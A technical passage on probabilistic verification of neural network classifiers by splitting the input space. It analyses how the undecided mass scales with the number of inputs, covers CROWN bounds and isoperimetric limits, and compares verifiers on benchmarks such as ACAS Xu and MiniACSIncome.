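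The factor of 16 appears only in the last rows. At first the cells are so large that nearly all of them are undecided, and splitting multiplies the number of undecided cells by more than 16 while the mass hardly falls. With many inputs, a verifier that cuts every input never gets past this phase. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so cutting each pixel's range once gives 2^784 cells. For a score that adds up all the pixels in the same way, nearly all of these cells are undecided.

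Slack in the score limits makes this worse. If the computed score range is r times as wide as the true one, the verifier needs cells r times narrower to reach the same undecided mass, which multiplies the number of undecided cells by r^d. The second form of the two-input braking network has r = 2 and needs 252 undecided cells where the first form needs 63. With five inputs, the same slack would multiply the number by 32, so tighter score limits help much more in higher dimensions.

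### Splitting only the undecided cells

A verifier that splits only undecided cells must also compute score limits for the larger cells it goes through on the way, but this adds little work. With d inputs, the number of undecided cells grows by a factor of 2^(d−1) per level, so the total number of computations is at most about four times the final number of undecided cells when d = 2, and close to twice that number when d is large.

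The ratio of computations with selective splitting to computations with a uniform grid is therefore two to four times the undecided mass. In the last row of the table, 2.13 · 0.0934 is about 0.2, and selective splitting does take a fifth as many computations as the uniform grid. Selective splitting saves many computations once the undecided mass is small, but none while most of the mass is undecided.

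Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021) prove a rate for this kind of splitting in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*. They want to bound the probability that a score exceeds a threshold when each evaluation is expensive, for example because it takes a physical experiment. Their algorithm evaluates the score at the center of a cube and uses a known constant L, the most the score can change per unit of distance, where distance means the largest change in any one input. A cube with side length h is decided if the score at its center is further than L · h/2 from the threshold. For the two-input braking score, L is 2 and this test gives the same limits as interval arithmetic.

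They make two further assumptions. The density of the inputs is at most K, and for every δ > 0, the inputs whose score is within δ of the threshold have a volume of at most M · δ. Let C = M · L. After n evaluations, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability is at most

8 · C^(d/(d−1)) · K · n^(−1/(d−1))

for two or more inputs. A uniform grid gives only n^(−1/d). With two inputs, selective splitting thus improves the rate from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1), but with five it improves it only from n^(−1/5) to n^(−1/4). With a single input the gap shrinks exponentially, because the boundary consists of isolated points and the number of undecided cells stays bounded.

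The constants are loose. In the two-input braking example, M is also 2, so C is 4. The 32-by-32 result takes 228 evaluations, since the whole square needs none. With that many evaluations, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.56, while the actual gap is 0.0615.

Bernard and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, no algorithm that can only evaluate the score at chosen points can achieve a better rate from n evaluations. A neural network verifier can also read the weights, so in the braking example it can find the linear expression x1 + x2 − 1 and compute the area on each side exactly, without a grid. According to *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024), the only known application of the theorem was a toy case with one input.

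A verifier can also shrink the undecided mass faster by choosing which inputs to cut. If the boundary is perpendicular to one axis, cutting only that input halves the undecided mass each time, however many other inputs there are. The d in these rates should therefore count only the inputs that affect where the boundary lies. For a network that takes readings from five sensors but whose output depends mostly on one, 16 is too pessimistic.

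### How large the boundary of a network is

The approximation c · A · h isn't a guarantee, because it ignores bends. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove an upper bound that includes them. Let the tube of radius ε be the set of all points within distance ε of a piecewise linear surface. In the plane, where the surface is a chain of line segments,

area of the tube ≤ 2ε · (total length) + πε² · (number of corners and endpoints)

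In d dimensions, the first term is 2ε times the area of the flat pieces. The second is πε² times the size of the edges where pieces meet, and so on down to single points.

No two points of a cube of side h are more than h√d apart, so every cell that the boundary crosses lies inside the tube of radius h√d around it. For uniform inputs, the volume of this tube is an upper bound on the mass of these cells. On the 32-by-32 grid of the braking example, the bound is 0.137, about twice the true value. The terms for edges and corners matter most when the boundary has many small pieces. The cells must then be smaller before the undecided mass starts to fall in proportion to h.

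To use the bound, one needs the area of the boundary. Tseran and Montúfar (2021), in *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks*, bound it for networks with random weights. Their main results concern maxout networks, in which each neuron returns the largest of several linear functions, but a corresponding result holds for ReLU networks. With two classes, the expected area of the decision boundary per unit of volume is at most

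2 · C_grad · C_bias

Here C_grad limits how steeply the values inside the network change with the input, on average over the random weights. C_bias limits the probability density of the biases, the constants that neurons add. The number of neurons does not appear in the bound, although a larger network may have larger gradients. With M classes, the bound is multiplied by M(M − 1)/2, the number of pairs of classes.

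The bound can be very weak. Hanin and Rolnick drew the biases in their experiments from a normal distribution with variance 10⁻⁶, whose density peaks at about 399. With these biases, the bound on the area is about 800 times C_grad.

Tseran and Montúfar also derive a lower bound on the expected distance from a uniformly random input to the decision boundary. For two classes, it is c/(8 · C_grad · C_bias), where c is an unspecified positive constant. For ten classes and at least nine inputs, the 8 becomes 1.8 · 10¹¹, so the bound is close to zero. An expected distance is also less useful here than an area, since it can be large even if a sizable share of inputs lies very close to the boundary.

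Both bounds are averages over random networks whose weights and biases have a probability density, so they do not apply to a particular trained network. Tseran and Montúfar leave the distributions that training produces to future work. Hanin and Rolnick measured distances during training on MNIST and found that the average distance to the nearest boundary between linear regions stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. But these boundaries are where some ReLU switches on or off, and crossing most of them does not change the class.

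Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, measured the decision boundaries of trained networks directly. For each measurement, they sampled 100,000 points, took one step from each in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and checked whether the class changed within a distance ε. They measured distance by the largest change in any one pixel. This suits box cells, because the boundary crosses a cube of side 2ε centered on an input exactly when it lies within ε of that input by this measure. The step can miss a nearby boundary, so apart from sampling error, the share of points whose class changed is a lower bound on the share within ε of the boundary.

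Near the training images of Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), the share grew roughly in proportion to ε, as it would for a flat boundary. On MNIST it grew faster at first, which Burfitt and colleagues attribute to curvature. This supports the linear approximation for small cells, but their main measurements used radii between 0.0003 and 0.003, and no verifier could divide a 784-pixel input space into cells that small.

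In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the boundary point nearest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then repeated the search in directions perpendicular to all the previous ones, up to 50 directions per image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with the number of directions, so the boundary is close to an image in many directions. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter. The training method had a much stronger effect on the boundary than the architecture or the test accuracy.

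A developer may thus be able to lower the undecided mass by training the classifier differently. The evidence is indirect, because 100 test images do not represent the input distribution of a generative program, and a search for the nearest boundary point may return one that is farther away. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) counts the linear pieces of a boundary exactly in an example with two inputs. Ordinary training gave 491 pieces, while adversarial training gave 254 and slightly better test accuracy. Fewer pieces mean fewer bends, but the count does not determine the undecided mass because it leaves out the length of each piece.

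### A lower limit on the boundary

No training method can make the boundary arbitrarily small while both classes remain common. For inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each input is independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes this precise. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state it as follows. If a set of inputs has probability p, the inputs within distance ε of the set have a probability of at least

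Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a single standard normal variable is at most t. Equality holds for a half-space, the set on one side of a flat boundary.

Suppose each class has probability 1/2, and let ε be 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ(0.1) = 0.5398, the inputs within 0.1 of the first class have a probability of at least 0.5398, of which at least 0.0398 belongs to the second class. Exchanging the classes gives another 0.0398. A straight line from any of these inputs to a nearby input of the other class crosses the boundary, so at least 0.0797 of the probability lies within 0.1 of the boundary. This holds for every classifier and any number of input variables. If one class has a probability of only 0.01, the minimum drops to 0.0054.

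Trained image classifiers seem to be close to this limit. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to test images and compared how often a network misclassified the noisy images with how far a typical noisy image was from the nearest error. For the five networks they examined, the distances were close to the largest the inequality allows, which would occur if the errors filled a half-space.

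The inequality concerns distances and sets no minimum on the undecided mass when cells can have any shape. Suppose the class depends only on the sign of x1. A verifier can cut at x1 = −0.001 and x1 = 0.001 without splitting any other coordinate. Only the thin middle cell is undecided, and its mass is 0.0008. The inequality still holds, but most inputs within 0.1 of the boundary are in the two large cells, which are decided.

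Prescott and colleagues extend the inequality to distances measured by the largest change in any one input, with the same minimum for a standard Gaussian. A cube of side 0.2 centered on a random input therefore contains both classes with probability at least 0.0797. A similar limit applies to the cells of a grid, which are not centered on the inputs, on average over all positions of the grid. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives a form of the inequality for very small distances. This form implies that the density-weighted area of the boundary is at least 0.399 when each class has probability 1/2. The undecided mass of a grid of small cubes of side h is then at least about 0.399 · h. With five inputs and h = 0.1, this is about 0.04. Even at the peak of the Gaussian density, a cube of this size has a probability of about 10⁻⁷, so at least 390,000 cubes must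 be undecided.

Similar limits hold for some other distributions. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) cites a theorem for independent inputs with certain symmetric densities, including the uniform one. It implies that any boundary cutting the unit cube into two equal volumes has an area of at least 1. The area is √2 for the braking car with two inputs and about 1.34 for the one with five, so neither boundary is much larger than the minimum.

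### The margin condition

Statistical learning theory has a similar way to describe how much probability lies near a boundary. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the label 1. The margin condition, which is associated with the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, requires that

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^α

for all t > 0 and some constants C and α. A large α means that few inputs have labels that are nearly a coin toss, which makes the best classifier easier to learn.

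Bernard and colleagues make an assumption about scores near the threshold that has the same form as the margin condition with α = 1, but uses the score instead of η and volume instead of probability. Their assumption also covers inputs whose score is exactly at the threshold, which the margin condition excludes. A verifier must account for these ties because they may stay undecided forever when the score bounds are loose.

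The exponent α determines how many more cells it takes to halve the undecided mass. Suppose the score changes at a steady rate across the boundary and the probability of a score within t of zero is proportional to t^α. The undecided mass is then proportional to h^α, while the number of cells that the boundary crosses still grows as 1/h^(d−1), so halving the mass multiplies the number of cells by 2^((d−1)/α). With five inputs, this factor is 16 for α = 1. It is only 4 for α = 2, where the density falls to zero in proportion to the distance from the boundary, and 256 for α = 1/2, where the density rises sharply near the boundary.

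In the best case, the boundary runs through a gap between the classes that contains no inputs. The undecided mass then reaches zero once the cells are small enough. Piwek and colleagues note that image classes can often be thought of as separated in this way. But the gap must exist in the distribution that the program draws from, and there is no gap if the program adds Gaussian noise to its inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, the isoperimetric inequality rules out any α above 1, provided that both classes have positive probability and the slope of the score is bounded.

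The margin condition describes how random the true labels are, whereas a verifier analyzes the score of a particular network. A badly trained network can place its boundary among common inputs even if the true classes are well separated.

### Why exact counting is hard

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, study how many inputs make a network violate a safety property. They treat the inputs as discrete, since a computer stores only finitely many digits. Their exact algorithm splits the input space into boxes until a complete verifier shows that each box contains only violations or none. In an example with two input variables, each rounded to two decimals, it finds violations at 8,951 of 10,201 points.

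Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, so computing a network's output probabilities exactly is #P-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network in which each violating input corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula. Researchers do not expect a polynomial-time algorithm for counting those solutions.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the count even to within a constant factor. Such an algorithm would have to return zero exactly when the count is zero, so it would determine whether a formula has any solution.

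A verifier for a generative program usually needs less than this. If the crash probability only has to be known to within 0.01, the interval [0, 0.01] is good enough, even though it does not settle whether the probability is zero. The argument about constant factors does not rule out a fast method for computing such intervals. Random sampling can produce them quickly, but they are correct only with high probability.

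The hardness result also concerns the worst case over all networks. The proof uses networks with one input per logical variable, so the hard cases have many inputs, and the result does not show that networks with two or five inputs are hard. Boetius and colleagues likewise point out that #P-hardness does not determine which problems are solvable in practice. Their verifier took 21 seconds on average for a case study on ACAS Xu, a set of five-input networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, while an earlier sound method took 33 minutes. For small numbers of inputs, the slack and the size of the boundary predict the computation required better than the complexity class does.

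### A cautious third branch

A developer might try to narrow the crash bounds by changing the program instead of the verifier. Suppose the car can also slow down, and does so whenever the score is close to zero. Slowing down leads to a crash with probability 0.1, compared with 0.01 for braking and 0.2 for continuing. The developer hopes that a mistake near the boundary now matters less.

Each mistake does matter less, but there are now two boundaries. Between braking and slowing down, the crash probabilities differ by 0.09, and between slowing down and continuing, they differ by 0.1. Let m₁ and m₂ be the undecided masses at these boundaries. If no cell touches both, the width of the crash bounds is

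0.09 · m₁ + 0.1 · m₂

If both masses equal the undecided mass m of the original boundary, the width is 0.19 · m, the same as without the third branch. Adding more branches doesn't change this as long as the crash probabilities increase step by step from 0.01 to 0.2, because the differences still add up to 0.19. If slowing down were riskier than continuing, say with a crash probability of 0.25, the differences would add up to 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29, and the bounds would be wider than without the third branch.

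The third branch can change where the boundaries lie. Suppose the two-input car on the 32-by-32 grid now brakes if x1 + x2 is at least 1.25, continues if the sum is below 0.75, and slows down in between. The new boundaries are closer to the corners of the square and therefore shorter. The boundary at 1.25 leaves 49 cells undecided and the one at 0.75 leaves 47, compared with 63 for the original boundary. The width of the crash bounds falls by about a quarter, from 0.0117 to 0.0089.

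Adding a cautious branch can also make the bounds wider. If the two classes are well separated, few inputs lie near the original boundary, where the score is zero. The cautious branch moves the boundaries toward the common inputs on either side. If the density-weighted area of each new boundary is twice that of the old one, the bounds become twice as wide.

With standard Gaussian inputs and flat boundaries, the developer can make the density-weighted area arbitrarily small by moving the boundaries outward. If the car brakes for only 1% of inputs and continues for another 1%, each boundary has a density-weighted area of 0.027 instead of 0.399, and the crash bounds are about 15 times narrower for cells of the same size. But the car slows down for the other 98% of inputs, so the classifier hardly affects how it drives.

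## Benchmarks of verifiers that split the input space

The undecided mass that a verifier reaches on a trained network depends on how tight its score limits are, which inputs it cuts and when it stops. Two recent verifiers handle these choices differently, and their results seem at first to conflict. One solves a problem from aircraft collision avoidance in seconds, but the paper on the other reports that the same kind of algorithm ran out of time after two hours on networks from the same family.

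### The ProbabilityBounds algorithm

The core of Boetius and colleagues' verifier is the algorithm introduced earlier, which they call ProbabilityBounds. It selects a batch of the undecided cells with the most mass, computes their score limits, and adds the mass of each decided cell to L or subtracts it from U. It works in batches because a modern processor can compute score limits for many cells in parallel. It then splits each cell in the batch that is still undecided into two along one input, and repeats the process.

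For the two-input braking car, halving the range of each input splits the input square into quarters. The verifier can decide only one of them, so the probability of braking lies in [0.25, 1]. Splitting each of the other three quarters into four narrows the interval to [0.375, 0.8125]. Both bounds are valid after every round of splitting, so a user can stop after any round and use the current interval.

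An unbounded input, such as a normally distributed one, has no midpoint to cut at, so the algorithm cuts it at 0 first and then moves outward, at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining tail has so little probability mass that the selection step no longer picks it. For correlated normal inputs, a user can start with independent ones and add a linear layer before the network to correlate them. The implementation's guarantees hold for exact arithmetic because it doesn't account for rounding errors, though Boetius and colleagues note that one could extend it to do so.

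### Score limits from CROWN

The algorithm computes its score limits with CROWN, which carries linear expressions through the network instead of plain intervals. Linear layers cause no loss. For a ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, CROWN encloses the bent function between two straight lines. The upper line connects the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is either z or 0. CROWN uses z if u is larger than −l, and 0 otherwise.

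CROWN then works backward from the score to the inputs. For an upper limit on the score, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative one by its lower line. For a lower limit, it does the reverse. The result is a linear expression in the inputs, whose largest or smallest value over a box is easy to compute. CROWN computes l and u for each neuron from limits for the earlier layers, which it can get from interval arithmetic or by running the same procedure on each layer in turn.

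Consider the score

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.6

for x between 0 and 1. It never exceeds −0.1, so a car with this guard never brakes. Two cells give the following limits:

| Cell | True range | Interval arithmetic | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.8] | [−0.2, −0.1] | [−0.5, 0.2] | [−0.2, −0.1] |
| [0.2, 0.7] | [−0.4, −0.1] | [−0.6, 0.1] | [−0.4, 0.1] |

On the first cell, the input of the second ReLU lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so CROWN uses the lower line x − 0.5. The x cancels, and the upper limit is x − (x − 0.5) − 0.6 = −0.1. This decides the cell, which interval arithmetic left undecided. On the second cell, the input lies in [−0.3, 0.2], so CROWN uses the lower line 0. The x does not cancel, the upper limit is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the cell stays undecided.

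Any lower line s · z with a slope s between 0 and 1 is also valid. On the second cell, this line gives the upper limit 0.1 − 0.2 · s, which is negative for every slope above 0.5, so any such slope is enough to decide the cell. A variant called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent, which takes more computation per cell.

Because CROWN switches between the two lower lines, splitting a cell can make a limit worse. For a single ReLU, CROWN's lower limit is 0 when the input is in [−3, 2], but −1 on the smaller cell [−1, 2]. Boetius and colleagues had to work around this in their convergence proof. Splitting a cell can't make the bounds L and U worse, because the algorithm never reopens a decided cell.

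CROWN takes more computation per cell than interval arithmetic, but the verifier was faster overall with CROWN on each of 18 fairness problems with two or three numerical inputs. It solved all 18 within 15 minutes each using CROWN, compared with 14 using interval arithmetic.

### Choosing which input to cut

The simplest rule cuts the longest edge of the cell. The estimated-gain rule (BaBSB in the paper) instead estimates how much each cut would help. It tries a cut along each input dimension, computes rough score limits for both halves by interval arithmetic, and records the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. It then makes the cut that brings one of these recorded limits closest to deciding a half.

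For example, the score 4·x1 + x2 − 2.5 has limits [−2.5, 2.5] on the unit square. Cutting x1 gives halves with limits [−2.5, 0.5] and [−0.5, 2.5], while cutting x2 gives [−2.5, 2] and [−2, 2.5]. The rule cuts x1 because that leaves the halves much closer to a decision. The longest-edge rule provides no basis for choosing between the cuts, because the two edges are equal.

On the same 18 fairness problems, the longest-edge rule solved only 8, although it was faster on four easy ones. The estimated-gain rule and the provably convergent mixture of the two rules both solved all 18. The mixture, which here cut the longest edge at every tenth level, took slightly longer. Even with two or three numerical inputs, the choice of cutting rule mattered more than the choice between CROWN and interval arithmetic.

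### ACAS Xu with two inputs and with five

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, describe ACAS Xu as an air-to-air collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal turns. A set of 45 neural networks provides a compressed approximation of the system, and researchers have used these networks as a verification benchmark for years. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score determines the advisory.

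In the case study with the mean of 21 seconds, Boetius and colleagues used 25 reference situations for one of these networks. They varied the inputs uniformly around each situation and bounded the probability of each of the five advisories, giving 125 problems. ProbabilityBounds ran on each problem until the interval was at most 0.001 wide. On a four-core processor from 2013, the median time was 6 seconds and the longest was 209 seconds. The 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, the earlier method, which does not use boxes, was measured on a better machine with different reference situations.

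But only two of the five inputs varied, each by at most 5% of its range in either direction, so for counting cells the problem is two-dimensional. The 21 seconds are therefore weak evidence of how the method performs when all five inputs vary.

Boetius and colleagues also ran a test in which all five inputs vary. It uses φ2, a standard ACAS Xu safety property for intruders that are far away and much slower. The network violates φ2 if "clear of conflict" gets the highest score, which makes it the least preferred advisory. The inputs are uniformly distributed over the situations that φ2 covers. For the network N4,3, ProbabilityBounds bounded the probability of a violation to [0.0017, 0.0292] after ten seconds and [0.0112, 0.0175] after an hour. ProVe_SLR, an exact counting tool, computed a probability of 0.0143 after almost nine hours on a newer machine with a graphics card.

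Two other properties, φ7 and φ8, were much harder. The table shows the width of the interval, which is the undecided mass, at three points in time.

| Property and network | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Reduction from 1 minute to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ2, N4,3 | 0.0165 | 0.0097 | 0.0062 | 2.7 times |
| φ2, N5,8 | 0.0155 | 0.0076 | 0.0059 | 2.6 times |
| φ2, N4,9 | 0.0155 | 0.0048 | 0.0021 | 7.4 times |
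| φ7, N1,9 | 0.8729 | 0.5166 | 0.3045 | 2.9 times |
| φ8, N2,9 | 0.5782 | 0.3430 | 0.1523 | 3.8 times |

Geometrically, the undecided mass with five inputs should fall like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of score-limit computations. If each computation takes the same time, running sixty times as long should reduce the mass by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. The reductions for three of the five problems are close to that. N4,9 improves much faster, roughly as expected with three inputs, perhaps because its boundary depends mainly on a few of its five inputs. Five problems are too few to confirm the rate, but the results don't suggest that trained networks are exempt from it.

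At this rate, narrowing the interval for N4,3 from 0.0062 to the 0.001 of the two-input study would take about 6.2⁴ hours, or two months. (ProVe_SLR finishes sooner in part because of its hardware. It also solves a counting problem in which inputs have finitely many digits, so its splitting must come to an end.)

### MiniACSIncome

To find the limits of their verifier, Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark called MiniACSIncome from US census data. In each version, a neural network with ten neurons predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The smallest version uses only the person's sex, and the larger ones add class of work, education, weekly hours, marital status, race, household relationship and age, in that order. The inputs follow a Bayesian network fitted to the data, which models how the variables depend on each other. The verifier must decide whether the rates of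 positive predictions for women and men satisfy a fairness threshold.

| Input variables | Possible inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s |
| 2 | 16 | 41 s |
| 3 | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | over 1 hour |

All the variables are discrete, so one can also run the network on every possible input. This is faster than the verifier for up to three variables and slower for four or more. From four to seven variables, the number of possible inputs grows about 800-fold, while the verifier's time grows only sixfold. But each added variable multiplies the verifier's time by a larger factor than the one before. The factor is 1.7 for the fifth variable, 1.8 for the sixth, 1.9 for the seventh and at least 2.7 for the eighth, which is age.

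This growth is milder than on ACAS Xu, partly because the verifier can stop as soon as its interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, even if the interval is still wide. In the braking example, the 4-by-4 grid is enough to show that the crash probability is at most 0.15, but showing that it is at most 0.11 takes the 32-by-32 grid. The difficulty of a threshold question thus depends on how far the true value is from the threshold, which nobody knows in advance.

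Boetius and colleagues tested networks with four input variables, using single layers of up to 10,000 neurons and networks of up to ten layers, and the running time hardly changed. This fits the geometric argument that running time depends on the size of the boundary rather than the number of neurons. The support is weak, though, because the large networks were no more accurate than the small ones and may have had equally simple boundaries.

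### Cells from a regression tree

A cut through the middle of a cell ignores where the boundary lies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to place the cuts. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the search starts with a box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. As in ProbabilityBounds, the algorithm picks the heaviest undecided cell, but then it proceeds differently:

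1. It draws points in the cell, some from the input distribution and some uniformly, and runs the network on them.
2. If both safe and unsafe points turn up, it draws more and discards most of those far from the boundary. It measures this distance by the network's output, since the distance in input space is hard to compute.
3. It fits a regression tree to the points. Such a tree cuts the cell along one input, then cuts each part again, and so on, and places each cut so that the outputs within a part vary as little as possible. A small adjustment favors cuts along inputs in which the points are widely spread.
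4. It takes the leaves of the tree as the new cells. They are boxes, and a tree of depth 5 has at most 32.
5. It computes score limits for each leaf with CROWN and sorts the leaves into safe, unsafe and undecided.

The samples affect only where the cuts go. An unlucky sample produces poor cells, but the bounds remain sound because a leaf's probability mass counts only after CROWN proves the leaf safe or unsafe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) also uses decision trees to propose regions, but relies on statistical guarantees about what the regions contain.

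It is less clear whether the interval always converges. Li and colleagues adapt the standard termination proof for branch and bound methods, which split a space and discard the parts they can settle. That proof requires every cell to shrink in every direction, but the adjustment in step 3 only makes cuts along long edges more likely.

Li and colleagues tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks with all five inputs random. After 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics card, the undecided mass was between 0.015 and 0.076. The smallest value came from the network they had used to choose the best of 250 combinations of settings. On the other eight networks, the undecided mass was at least 0.027.

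The other benchmark is a controller that lands the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket in simulation. Its nine inputs are the rocket's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and the previous engine settings. The safety properties require the controller to counteract a worsening tilt. On four combinations of network and property, the undecided mass was 0.079, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.65, and each run took less than three minutes without parallel computation. ProbStar, a method that does not rely on boxes, left more mass undecided on every network in both benchmarks.

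If these networks were guards in the braking program, where the two branches lead to a crash with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2, the ACAS Xu results would give intervals for the crash probability between 0.003 and 0.015 wide. The worst rocket result would give an interval 0.12 wide, compared with 0.19 if nothing were known about the classifier.

Most of the improvement came from how the tree places its cuts. When Li and colleagues replaced the boundary-aware criterion with cutting the longest edge, the average undecided mass rose from 0.25 to 0.92 on the rocket lander and from 0.034 to 0.065 on ACAS Xu. The mix of uniform and distributional sampling made little difference.

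The best schedule also differed between the two benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, cutting the longest edge at first and switching to the boundary-aware criterion later worked best, while using that criterion from the start gave 0.061. On the rocket lander, the criterion helped only when used from the start, and all three delayed schedules gave 0.92, the same as never switching. When the method switches depends on how much probability it has already covered, and longest-edge cuts decided only 8% of the probability, so the delayed schedules presumably never switched.

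### Many light cells

The runs stopped after less than three minutes with an undecided mass of 0.65 because they met a stopping rule, not because they ran out of time. The published algorithm continues until the total undecided mass is below a chosen limit. To save time, Li and colleagues used a weaker rule in the experiments and stopped when the heaviest undecided cell was below a limit, which was 0.00001 for ACAS Xu. The method sets aside cells lighter than this limit and never splits them again. It assumes nothing about them, so their mass stays in the gap between L and U.

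Limiting the mass of each undecided cell does not usefully limit their total mass, because there can be many cells. With a limit of 0.00001 per cell, a total of 0.076 requires at least 7,600 undecided cells. For the rocket lander, the limit was 0.001, so a total of 0.65 requires at least 650.

The five-input braking car shows how large the total can get even without slack. Suppose a verifier halves undecided cells along their longest edge until each has a mass below 0.00001. This takes 17 halvings, four along each of two inputs and three along each of the other three. The 38,566 cells still undecided each have a mass of 0.0000076 and together hold 0.294 of the probability. Lowering the limit to 0.000001 takes three more halvings, which gives 16 cells per side and leaves a mass of 0.186 undecided.

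Lowering the limit on each cell's mass by a factor of 10 reduced the total undecided mass by a factor of only 1.6. With d inputs, the mass of a cell of width h is proportional to h^d, but the total undecided mass is proportional to h, so the total is proportional to the d-th root of the limit. Halving the total requires a limit 32 times lower with five inputs and 512 times lower with nine.

The rule is even weaker for the rocket lander. Ten halvings reduce a mass of 1 to less than 0.001, and with nine inputs that is about one cut per input. In a nine-input version of the braking car, 1,021 of the 1,024 cells are still undecided after ten halvings. The 0.92 that longest-edge cuts left on the rocket lander is therefore expected. The regression tree did much better with the same limit because it could make its few cuts on the inputs that mattered.

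So these methods would give narrower intervals than the published ones if they were run with a lower limit. But with nine inputs and cells that shrink evenly, each halving of the undecided mass would take about 256 times as many cells.

### Two hours and 21 seconds

Li and colleagues compared their method with a basic branch-and-bound algorithm, for which they cite Boetius and colleagues. The basic algorithm did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks. This test differed in several ways from the one that gave the 21-second figure.

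The most important is that five inputs varied in one experiment and two in the other. A fairer comparison is with the runs of ProbabilityBounds on φ2, which cover eight of the same nine networks with all five inputs random:

| Network | Undecided mass, ProbabilityBounds, uniform inputs, 60 s | Undecided mass, regression tree, Gaussian inputs | Time, regression tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2,2 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 241 s |
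| N2,9 | 0.013 | 0.046 | 249 s |
| N3,1 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 190 s |
| N3,6 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 360 s |
| N3,7 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 386 s |
| N4,1 | 0.015 | 0.038 | 155 s |
| N4,7 | 0.023 | 0.066 | 382 s |
| N5,3 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 81 s |

Branch and bound can evidently produce informative intervals for networks with five inputs within a minute, even on an old processor. But the table does not show that it is better than the regression tree, because the two methods bound the probability of a violation under different input distributions. For N3,1, the upper bound from ProbabilityBounds is 0.0274 under uniform inputs, while the lower bound from the regression tree is 0.0279 under Gaussian inputs.

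The input distribution can greatly affect how hard a problem is. ProbabilityBounds solved one of the fairness problems in 56 seconds when the inputs could take unrealistic values, such as a negative age. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, it could not solve the problem in 15 minutes. They attribute this to much more of the probability now lying around an intricate part of the boundary. A Gaussian that puts a lot of mass near the boundary of φ2 could have the same effect, though neither paper tests this.

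The two papers also describe the property differently. Boetius and colleagues count an output as a violation if "clear of conflict" has the highest score. Li and colleagues call an output unsafe if that advisory has the lowest score, which would mean that the network chooses it. Under that definition, the unsafe probability would be how often the network advises no turn when the intruder is distant and slow, and one would expect it to do so usually. Their bounds put the unsafe probability below 0.09 on every network, so they probably tested the usual property, in which the highest score is the violation, and misdescribed it.

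The cutting rule may also have contributed to the time-outs. The baseline halves the longest edge, the rule that solved 8 of the 18 fairness problems, whereas Boetius and colleagues used estimated gain in their main experiments. But the rule alone can't explain the time-outs, because the ACAS Xu runs finished in 279 seconds on average when Li and colleagues made their own trees cut along the longest edge. The number of cells processed at once may also have mattered. At most 100,000 separate cells can have a mass above 0.00001 at the same time, so meeting the stopping rule should take between a few hundred thousand and a few million score-limit computations. That is feasible in two hours with large batches, but perhaps not if the baseline processed its cells in small groups.

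A time-out means that the baseline still had an undecided cell with mass above 0.00001, but it doesn't show what the bounds were at that moment. Li and colleagues give no intervals for these runs, but they do for another experiment, which used versions of the networks with the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. There the baseline had up to 30 minutes with a graphics card. Its undecided mass was between 0.016 and 0.23, compared with 0.014 to 0.078 for the regression tree, which was also faster on every network. The advantage was small on two networks and large on most of the others. This is the best evidence that boundary-aware cuts help, since both methods were run on the same networks and inputs with the same stopping rule. Nobody has tested estimated gain on these problems, so it isn't known how the regression tree compares with it.

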